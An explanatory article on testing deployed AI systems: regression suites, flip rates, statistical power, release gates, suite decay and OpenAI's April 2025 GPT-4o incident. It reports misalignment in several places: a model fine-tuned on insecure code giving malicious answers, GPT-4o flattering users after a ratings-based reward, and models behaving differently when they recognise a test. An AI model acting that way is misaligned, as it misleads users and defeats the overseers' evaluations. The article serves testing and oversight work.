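# Testing deployed AI for safety: regression suites, simulation and learning from production incidents

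## Why a learned system must be tested again after every change

Software quality assurance means checking that a program behaves as its makers intend, before and during use. Engineers developed most of its methods for programs in which people wrote every rule. Chatbots, coding agents and driverless cars are learned systems, which means that most of their behaviour comes from training on data. Their developers still rely on the older methods, but several of the assumptions behind those methods do not hold for learned systems.

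### How developers test ordinary software

An ordinary program starts from a specification, which states what the program should do with each kind of input. A test pairs one input with the result that the specification requires. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on engineering practice at Google, Bender gives the example of a calculator that has to subtract 5 from 2. The test passes if the answer is −3. Nobody can try every input, so SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, part of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain.

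Developers keep their tests and run them again after each change, because a repair in one place often breaks something in another. A regression is something that the previous version did acceptably and the new version does not. A regression suite is the stored set of cases that developers re-run to look for regressions. They run it on the candidate, the new version they are considering for release. Many teams also set a release gate, a rule that blocks the release unless the candidate reaches stated test results. *Regression testing*, a glossary entry from the software-testing company imbus, gives the standard definition, which also covers changes to the environment in which a program runs, so a program can need retesting even when nobody has changed its code.

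Bender's evidence that this routine works is the history of Google Web Server, the program that answers search queries. At one point around 2005, more than 80% of its releases contained bugs that affected users and that engineers had to roll back. The team's technical lead then required tests with every code change, and the team ran them continuously. Emergency releases fell by half within a year, even though the number of code changes kept reaching new highs. This evidence is the company's own before-and-after account, with no comparison group.

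### What breaks when the behaviour is learned

Nobody has a full specification for a chatbot. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, notes that developers often describe what they want only in words such as "helpful" or "harmless". These words don't define what counts as passing a test. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) suggests breaking them into smaller properties that a program can check, such as whether a support assistant replies within five seconds and offers a next step. This helps, but an assistant can meet both conditions and still give bad advice.

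Many questions also have more than one right answer. Two sentences can name Paris as the capital of France in different words, and a test that requires an exact match will fail one of them. Developers therefore need a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, to judge whether an output is acceptable. Graders also make mistakes. In Commey's rough summary of earlier studies, the correlation between model graders and human judgements is 0.70 to 0.85, varying a good deal with the task.

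Another problem is that the same input can produce different outputs. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, but their answers can still vary with that randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, on a setting at which it always takes the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

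The cause was the other traffic on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model chooses. When He's team rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers came out identical. But in a separate trial with a smaller model, an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. Developers who don't want to accept that slowdown have to run a case several times before they call a changed answer a regression.

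The last difference is probably the most important for safety. In ordinary code, an engineer can usually trace which parts depend on the line that changed, but training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. When the company trained its models to support an optional "Nerdy" personality, the scoring unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But as mentions of these creatures increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them.

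*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe case, produced deliberately. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. The original model gave none, and similar training on secure code did not have this effect. Ordinary updates are not built from sabotaged data, so the 20% figure does not predict their effects. But the result shows that re-running only the coding tests is not enough when a developer changes how a model writes code.

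A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of openly available chat models on tests of trustworthiness, and the newer generation scored worse in 19 of 40 comparisons. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 expected from chance under the paper's rough model.

Ordinary tests are still quite useful. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a language-model product into three layers: the surrounding software, the part that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. Conventional tests still work on the surrounding software, but they need adapting for prompt assembly. Ma and colleagues argue that developers need statistical methods to test the model itself. Errors also spread between layers, for instance when a formatting bug in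 the surrounding software garbles the prompt and the model answers the garbled version.

### What counts as a change

Replacing the model is only the most visible kind of update. A developer can alter the behaviour of a learned system through any of these:

- **Model weights**, the numbers that training adjusts. A supplier can replace them without renaming the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.
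- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Commey added some generic good-practice rules to the prompts of a small model whose job was to answer from supplied documents with citations. It had passed 26 of 30 checks, and with the extra rules it passed 9.
- **Tools and documents**, meaning the programs that a model can call and the texts it can look up. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends re-running a frozen regression suite after any major update to the documents, just as after a change of model.
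- **Settings.** Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts how the company lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent from high to medium to cut delays, and then restored it after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.
- **Serving software**, the code that runs the model and passes text to and from it. In the same period a bug in Anthropic's caching code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made the agent forgetful although its weights were the same as before.

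Engineers knew about this problem before chatbots existed. In *Larger Testing*, another chapter on Google's practice, Graves calls configuration changes the number one reason for the company's major outages. With hosted models, the customer may also not hear about a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, found that database code from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests an unannounced change to the supplier's infrastructure as the cause. That may be right, but one changed result could just as well reflect the run-to-run variation that He's team measured.

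### Known failures and unforeseen ones

After a change, testers need to find out whether the system still does what it did before and what it does that nobody thought to test. These two questions are easy to confuse.

A regression suite is good at detecting failures that somebody has already seen or imagined and turned into a test case, but it gives almost no information about unforeseen ones. Graves notes that unit tests, the small tests engineers write for single pieces of code, are limited by the engineer's imagination, whereas most of the problems users find are ones nobody anticipated. If the developers had anticipated them, they would have fixed most of them before release. A changed system can therefore pass every test in the suite and still have a serious new fault.

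To look for unforeseen failures, testers vary what they test instead of repeating the same cases. They use the product in unusual ways, or compare the old and new versions on a large sample of real traffic and investigate every difference. Regression tests and searches for new failures also use different data. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, describes stored suites of perhaps a hundred or more purpose-built examples, cheap enough to run constantly. Conversations sampled from live use usually have no reference answer, so graders have to judge them without one. When a developer finds a new kind of failure in these conversations, they can add it to the suite so that later versions are tested for it.

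### The path of a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update, lists the company's usual checks in order: stored evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations that can block a launch, a trial with a small number of users, and the full rollout. Other developers add simulation or replay before any user is involved. Together these make seven stages, and developers can learn something from each that they cannot learn from the others.

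1. **Stored tests** are cheap enough to repeat after every edit, so they can tie a known failure to the particular edit that caused it.
2. **Expert hands-on testing** lets people who know the product notice that something is off before anyone has a measure for it.
3. **Simulation or replay** puts the candidate through invented situations or recorded real inputs, so developers can examine rare and dangerous cases in bulk without exposing a user.
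4. **A small live trial** gives the first view of how people respond to the candidate, next to a group still using the old version.
5. **Full release** brings the whole range of users and the full load, and with them failures too rare for a small trial.
6. **Monitoring** follows complaints, ratings and samples of use over weeks, long enough for slow trends and delayed harm to become visible.
7. **Rollback**, the return to the previous version, limits the damage and also gives evidence about the cause, since a fault that disappears with the update probably came from it.

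A staged release starts with a live trial, in which developers give the new version to a small share of users, and they widen the share if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, from its handbook on running large services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If everyone receives it at once, 20% of all requests fail. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 1%, though the users in that 5% still experience the failures. Google accepts some failures at this stage because test environments never match real use exactly, so some defects will get through earlier testing.

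### An invented example: a shortened prompt

Suppose a shop that sells electric heaters has a customer-service assistant that handles 1,000 conversations a day. Its system prompt has grown long and expensive, so a developer cuts it by two thirds. The deleted lines include the 30-day limit on refunds and an instruction to begin by telling any customer who mentions smoke or a hot smell to unplug the heater.

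The regression suite detects within minutes that the shortened prompt is missing the refund limit. In one stored case, a customer asks for a refund on day 45. The assistant now agrees, so the gate blocks the release and the developer restores the line. The assistant also passes a case in which a customer reports a smoking heater, because the model gives sensible advice about smoke without being instructed to. But no stored case has a customer who, six messages into an argument about a refund, mentions that the product "smells a bit hot". With the shortened prompt, the assistant ignores that remark and keeps discussing the refund.

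An expert tester with experience of heaters might try that, but one who spends the afternoon on tone and refund rules will not. If one conversation in 2,000 contains such a remark, a replay of the past month's 30,000 conversations will include about 15 of them. That is enough to reveal the problem if the shop has set the grader to check for missed hazards, but a grader that scores only politeness and refund accuracy will pass all 15.

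A live trial with 5% of customers for two days covers 100 conversations, so the chance that the situation comes up even once is about one in twenty. After full release it comes up every other day. Ratings may well improve in the meantime because the answers are shorter, and monitoring that relies on ratings will show a success until someone reports a scorched wall. The shop can restore the old prompt that afternoon and add the "smells a bit hot" conversation to its suite.

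## How a regression suite is built, run and worn out

The developer adds the heater shop's "smells a bit hot" conversation to the cases it will run on every later version. The procedure has five steps: choose the cases, choose a grader, run the old and new versions on the same cases, compare the results case by case, and apply a gate. The comparison is the hard part because a learned system's answers vary from run to run, and its total score can rise even as it starts failing at some things it used to do well.

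### Choosing the cases

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends starting from written rules for what the system must do, what it must not do, and when it must decline because it lacks evidence. Testers then write situations for each rule, covering ordinary requests, borderline requests, failures in something the system depends on, and hostile requests. For the heater shop's refund rule, these could be a return on day 10, a return on day 30 itself, a request that arrives while the order database is down, and a customer who claims to be a manager and demands an exception. Each situation is turned into many test cases with different wording.

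Song suggests that 8 to 20 situations are enough to start with when testing one important decision. At least two experts should independently label a sample of real cases before anyone relies on the labels. If they keep disagreeing, the rule is probably ambiguous.

Developers also add failures from real use as they find them, so a mature suite usually has a much higher share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic. This makes its pass rate a poor estimate of how often users get a good answer. To estimate that, developers need a random sample of real requests.

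Running time limits how many cases a team can use. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tests whether part of a suite can be used to estimate the score on the full suite. It studies a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main suite has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run, and the study collected 574 runs over 52 days, or about eleven a day. A fixed set of 200 questions, spread evenly from easy to hard, estimated the full score with an average error of 1.4 percentage points. Choosing each question based on the previous answers reduced the error to about 1.0 point, but Meta adopted fixed sets because they are simpler to operate and give the same questions every time.

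She and Lin did not measure how many regressions the smaller sets miss. An average error of 1.4 points is acceptable for following a trend, but it could hide most of a two-point fall. A shortened suite also can't detect a failure in a safety case that it leaves out. Song's answer is to run every safety case after each change, along with previously fixed failures and the cases for the rule under revision, and to sample only from the ordinary requests.

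### Choosing the grader

A short program can check a refund date, but some checks need another model as the grader. How developers question that model affects how much they can trust its answer.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, compared two ways of grading conversations with a business-analysis agent. In the first, a model gave an overall judgement. In the second, it answered narrow factual questions, such as whether the user had repeated a request, and fixed rules turned its answers into a verdict. Two Claude models did the same grading, and Ren and Ahn measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On how each conversation turned out, kappa was 0.63 for overall judgements and 0.81 for verdicts built from narrow questions. Two models from one developer may share the same mistakes, and Ren and Ahn name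 a set of human judgements as the next step.

They also found a more basic error in their own setup. To save money, they had given the graders only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. About 90% of the reports seemed free of contradictions in these excerpts, but when the graders read 20 reports in full, they found contradictions in 19.

Whether a test shows a regression can also depend on the grader. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive GPT models on a test of following instructions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under a strict grader but by only 0.04 points under one that forgives small formatting differences, so most of the fall came from formatting. A person reading the replies might not notice, but a program that expects an exact format would fail, so the right grader depends on who or what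 uses the output. Developers should also use the same grader for both versions. If they change it, they have to grade the old version again before comparing scores.

### Comparing the versions case by case

A negative flip is a single case that the old version passes and the new version fails. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's successes that the new version loses:

negative flip rate = P(new wrong | old right)

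Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases and the two versions produce these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| **Old version fails** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The score has risen from 900 to 910. But 60 of the 900 cases that used to pass now fail, so the negative flip rate is 60/900, or 6.7%. Some papers divide by all the cases instead, which gives 6.0% here. The choice of denominator matters much more when the old version is weak, as one of the updates in the next study shows.

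Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in five updates of small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They ran six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding on each update, for a total of 30 comparisons. The new version scored higher in 29, but the negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong, ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from a Mistral update on 5,000 mathematics problems. The old model had got only 449 right, and the new one failed 248 of those, or about 5% of the whole set.

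Not all of these flips reflect lost abilities. Each model answered each question once, and scores on one multiple-choice test were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the old model's right answers on that test must have been lucky guesses, and a new model would get some of those questions wrong even if it knew just as much.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, checks whether a difference in score could be chance. It leaves out the 870 cases in the table on which the versions agree, since these can't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 130 cases would be as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip, divided by their sum:

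(70 − 60)² / (70 + 60) = 100 / 130 = 0.77

At the usual 5% level, the statistic has to exceed 3.84 to count as evidence of a difference. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. Song uses a variant that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 0.62. With either formula, the gain of ten cases is within noise, yet 60 cases that used to pass now fail. With 130 flips, the split would have to reach 77 to 53 for the gain to be statistically significant.

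McNemar's test would give 0.77 whether the 60 failures were clumsy sentences or missed fire hazards, so somebody has to read them.

A flip may also appear only when the wording changes. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) built a tool, described in *Alteron*, that makes altered copies of stored examples. Some of the alterations, such as extra spaces, different capitals or a typing error, should not change the right answer. For examples that both the old and new versions of a model classify correctly in their original form, the tool checks whether the new version does worse on the altered copies. They tested it on small text classifiers through three updates: retraining, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and storing the model's numbers less precisely.

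Across 81 comparisons, Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block release under the tool's settings. After one retraining, accuracy on the original examples rose from 46% to 73%, while the pass rate on copies with extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. A suite with only one wording per case can therefore miss a large loss of reliability. The classifiers were much simpler than today's chatbots, so the count of regressions doesn't indicate how often chatbot updates go wrong.

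Developers could save a lot of testing if they could predict which inputs will flip. They could send those to the old model and everything else to the new one. Sheng and Lu tried several predictors, including the new model's confidence and how far its word probabilities had moved from the old model's. No predictor was best across all tasks and updates. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and the change in probabilities helped more often on code and the harder mathematics.

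The predictions also got worse under realistic conditions. On one large knowledge test, ranking by the new model's confidence put a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those figures cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, which nobody can identify in live use. Without that information, they fell to 59% to 63%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model, which gave a clear gain in one of three trials, of 1.8 points. For now, developers have to run the cases to find out which answers flip.

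### Separating regressions from chance

Some of the 60 failures in the worked example may be run-to-run variation. Running each case several times shows how much its pass rate has actually changed.

Xu and Wu did this on a large scale, putting 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each and collecting 135,000 answers. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and a statistical test, adjusted for the number of questions, ruled out chance. To check the method, they randomly shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times and found essentially no false alarms.

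Xu and Wu tested the three possible upgrades among three models on three sets of questions, which gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the upgraded model was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. In the six where the total score rose, it was reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models had mixed results, so an ordinary workload may show less change.

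They also checked what a developer would have seen by asking each question only once. A single pair of answers can't establish a change statistically, so single runs could not have established any of the 457 reliable changes. They showed 175 right-to-wrong flips. The 50 runs confirmed 87 of these as regressions, and the rest were unconfirmed, too small to matter or, in a few cases, real improvements. The single runs missed the other 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. If the worked example followed the same pattern, about 30 of its 60 negative flips would be real regressions, and it would have missed more than 30 others.

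How many runs a team needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to catch. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a fall when there is one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a standard formula for the number of independent runs, n, of each version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the old pass rate and q the new one. The value of z₁ sets the rate of false alarms. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level, at which an unchanged system fails the test one time in twenty. The value of z₂ sets the power, and is 0.842 for 80%. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the formula gives

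n = 6.18 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 1,740

The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | about 110 |
| 95% | 90% | about 340 |
| 95% | 93% | about 1,740 |
| 95% | 94% | about 6,420 |

A suite of a few hundred cases, run once, can detect a large drop in the pass rate but will usually miss a drop of one or two percentage points. In a service with a million conversations a day, a two-point drop means 20,000 more failures daily.

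Using the same cases for both versions can reduce the number needed. If 3% of cases break and 1% get fixed, the score again falls by two points, but the corresponding formula for paired results gives only about 620 cases. The reduction comes from the many cases on which the versions agree, and it disappears when the versions fail independently.

Repeating a small set of cases is no substitute for adding more. A team that runs 87 cases 20 times each will have 1,740 runs and know very precisely how the system does on those cases, but it will have learned little about how the system does on others.

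The same problem arises when many results come from one user. Ren and Ahn took logs from 1,136 users of their agent and randomly split the users into two halves, 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same system, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. When they treated every exchange as independent, at least one of seven measures gave a false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate by themselves. When they treated each user as a unit and adjusted the thresholds, the figure fell to 4.5%.

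This repetition can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models, at $5 to $15 a run. Many agents cost far less to run, though. Bhardwaj's own experiments used 7,605 runs across five models and cost $227, or about three cents a run.

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, reduces the number of runs in several ways. It has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the evidence could support either a pass or a fail. Suppose a team requires an 85% pass rate. If an agent passes 45 of 50 runs (90%), its true rate could still plausibly be below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200, also 90%, the verdict is a pass.

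AgentAssay also uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The stopping rule has to be part of the test from the start, because a team that repeats an ordinary test until it likes the result will approve many bad versions.

Another technique in AgentAssay compares how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. It converts the record of each run, including which tools the agent called and in what pattern, into a short list of numbers. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But an agent that takes a different route is not necessarily worse, so this kind of alarm is a reason to investigate, not enough on its own to block a release.

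### Applying the gate

The simplest gate requires the candidate's total score to be no lower than the old version's. That rule would have approved all six upgrades in which Xu and Wu found a higher score, along with their regressions. Most proposals therefore add separate limits for different kinds of case, and certain failures that block a candidate whatever its total score.

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested such a gate on systems that sort customer-support requests. The gate fails any candidate that breaks a policy, for instance by asking a customer for a password, however high its overall score. When Maiorano removed key safety instructions from the prompt, the policy pass rate fell by more than 90 points on both sets of requests, and the gate blocked the change. Any reasonable gate should catch a fall that large, so the trial shows that the mechanism works but gives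 little evidence about how it handles subtler faults.

Song applies a stricter rule to safety cases. The system must pass all three to five runs of each case, because a leak of personal data in one run out of five is still a leak. In an invented example, the rule blocks a new prompt that raises the total score from 91% to 93.5% but also approves product reviews containing personal data in 3 of 20 test cases.

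Even with five runs, a tester has a 77% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 20 runs. The tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Teams that can't run every case that many times could reserve the repetition for the few failures that would do the most harm.

The opposite problem is too many false alarms. If a team tests 100 groups of cases separately at the 5% level, an unchanged system will fail about five of them. Statistical corrections, such as those Bhardwaj and Xu and Wu use, reduce these alarms but also make real regressions harder to detect.

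Ren and Ahn measured how sensitive a gate remains after that trade. Their gate uses logs of real use instead of stored cases, but the statistics are the same. They put artificial faults into half of the logs and recorded how large each fault had to be for the gate to catch it 80% of the time. The agent normally failed to deliver an answer in 3.6% of exchanges, and that rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling. Response time had to increase by 46%, and the share of users' messages that repeated an earlier request had to rise from 13.6% to about 32%.

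These results are for one agent at its level of traffic, and a busier service could detect smaller changes. Ren and Ahn had not yet used the gate on a real release. They spread the artificial faults randomly across users, whereas a real fault may affect only one kind of request and barely change the average.

### Why a re-used suite gives inflated scores

A suite loses value as developers use it to choose between candidates. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a prompt, and all of them would pass 90% of an unlimited supply of similar cases. The team tests them on a suite of 500 cases and keeps the best. Chance alone makes each score vary, with a standard deviation of

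√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is too high by about 1.87 × 1.34 = 2.5 points. The team sees roughly 92.5% and thinks it has found an improvement, but on new cases the winner would score about 90%, like the other 19.

This can defeat a release gate. If the gate requires 92%, each of these candidates has about an 8% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is nearly 80%.

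The calculation assumes that the 20 scores vary independently. Real candidates are tested on the same cases and usually behave alike, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the inflation of the winner's score smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between scores, the inflation is half as large, about 1.25 points, which is still more than many of the improvements that teams celebrate.

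Developers also rarely write all their candidates in advance. They write each new version after seeing what the last one got wrong, so it carries some information about the suite. Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015), a holdout being data that researchers keep back to check their results. In one experiment the data were pure noise, so no method could truly predict with better than 50% accuracy. An analyst who used the holdout to select promising variables, and then measured accuracy on the same holdout, still got more than 60%.

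Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the holdout. The program compares the results on the training data and the holdout, and reports only the training result if the two are close. Otherwise, it reports the holdout result with a little random noise added. The analyst learns so little about individual holdout cases that the same data can be used to answer many more questions. But the method needs a lot of data, and on a suite of 500 cases the noise would obscure small differences. The method also hides individual failures, which developers most want to see.

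Heavy re-use of a test set sometimes does less harm than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had re-used for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order. The team thought the new images were slightly harder and found little sign that re-use had caused the drop. But the original test set has 50,000 images, and a suite of 500 is much easier to overfit by accident.

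### Training on the cases, and cases that go stale

A suite can also become less useful as developers fix the failures it finds. Boris Beizer called this the "pesticide paradox" in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), comparing the bugs that a set of tests can't find to insects that survive a pesticide. Once a team has fixed every failure in its suite, all the remaining failures lie outside it, and a 100% pass rate gives very little information about how many there are.

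The damage is greater when the cases become part of the system. Suppose the heater shop's developer adds a line to the prompt telling the model to advise customers to unplug the heater if they say it "smells a bit hot". The stored case now passes, but a customer who mentions "a funny whiff from the back" may get no warning, and the suite can no longer reveal the gap. Putting failed cases into a model's training data can have the same effect, and so can publishing a suite, because developers train models on text from the web. A model may also recognise a stored case as a test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

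Automatic tools speed this up. Some programs now rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the version that scores best, which is the 20-candidate problem on a larger scale. Song's rule is that such a program must never be able to change the criteria it is scored against.

Other cases become outdated because the world changes. If the heater shop extends its refund limit to 60 days, the stored case about day 45 will mark every correct version as a failure until someone updates it.

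Cases can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one version from another. Before their main study, Xu and Wu tried 30 questions from each of several public tests, looking for questions that at least one of the three GPT models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. They found two in MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test. The models nearly always passed or nearly always failed the other 28, so those questions were little help in judging which version was better.

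An easy case may still be worth keeping to catch regressions. She and Lin tried to save time by reusing old results for questions whose results had not changed for a week. Even when they skipped only questions with a perfectly constant record, about 18% of the suite, the estimated score was off by 0.8 points on average, evidently because some of those results had changed.

### Renewing a suite

One remedy is to keep some cases hidden. Song recommends a protected set that developers can't use while adjusting a prompt and that the team runs only before a release. If someone has to open a hidden case to find out why it failed, the team moves it to the ordinary suite and writes a replacement.

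This takes expert time, which Song considers scarcer than engineering time. The hidden set also has to be large enough to detect a fall in the pass rate. With 200 cases and a normal pass rate of 95%, the formula above gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the rate drops by about seven percentage points or more. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives each hidden case the first time the team uses it, so the team has to trust the supplier not to train on it.

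Variants of existing cases take less work. Alteron alters cases by fixed rules that determine whether the answer should change, so nobody has to label the copies again. Developers can also have a model rephrase each case before every run, so that a prompt that matches only one exact sentence no longer passes. Some alterations accidentally change the meaning, and somebody has to check for that. Hossain and colleagues had their tool automatically reject and log invalid copies. Variants are also limited to the idea behind the original case. A hundred rewordings of "smells a bit hot" test that hazard thoroughly, but they don't test whether the system recognises the danger of a frayed cable.

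Retiring old cases makes a suite quicker to run and removes answers that are no longer right. But a team may retire the cases that its candidate version fails. Song would therefore let a team retire a case only after a review, and never to get a failing version through. Song also wants the case for every fixed failure to stay in the suite permanently, so the suite keeps growing and costs more each year.

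Any change to the cases also breaks the comparison with earlier scores, so the team has to rerun the old version on the revised suite. That may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. She and Lin advise teams that run only part of a suite to run the whole suite from time to time to check the estimate, and to reselect the smaller set after any major change to the model, prompts or tools.

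## Releases that passed their tests and failed in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of updates that passed their usual checks and then went wrong for users. OpenAI's account concerns one ChatGPT update in April 2025. Anthropic's two accounts cover six faults, three in August and September 2025 and three in March and April 2026. The companies chose which failures to write about and what to disclose, and outsiders can check only parts of what they wrote. Users had complained loudly about the problems in all three accounts, and a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a public explanation. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how checks fail, but they give no evidence of how often this happens.

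### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including some to memory and some that brought in fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which is the score given to the model's answers during this stage of training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a weighted mix of signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main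 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small weight can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer wins. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the score, the totals are:

honest answer: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

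flattering answer: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training now favours flattery, even though 80% of the score still comes from a signal that prefers honesty.

The update did well on stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

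The live trial also looked good. OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers from one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

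OpenAI's trial could not have revealed the model's sycophancy, because it measured approval. It tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, all of which rise when users enjoy flattery. Training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a good trial result was not independent evidence that the model was better. A bigger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Researchers already knew about this risk. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study that found preference models often favour "convincingly-written sycophantic responses" over more accurate ones.

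The best warning came from people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. In both accounts, the company went ahead because users in the trial liked the model.

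Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. HH had been in use for about five days.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. Comparing HH with GG could have shown that HH was worse, but not that GG was already sycophantic. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three people who died. It did not attribute these cases to the April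 update.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the live trial looked good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and promised to describe the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. A sycophancy test had been feasible since at least 2022, when Anthropic developed one.

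### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

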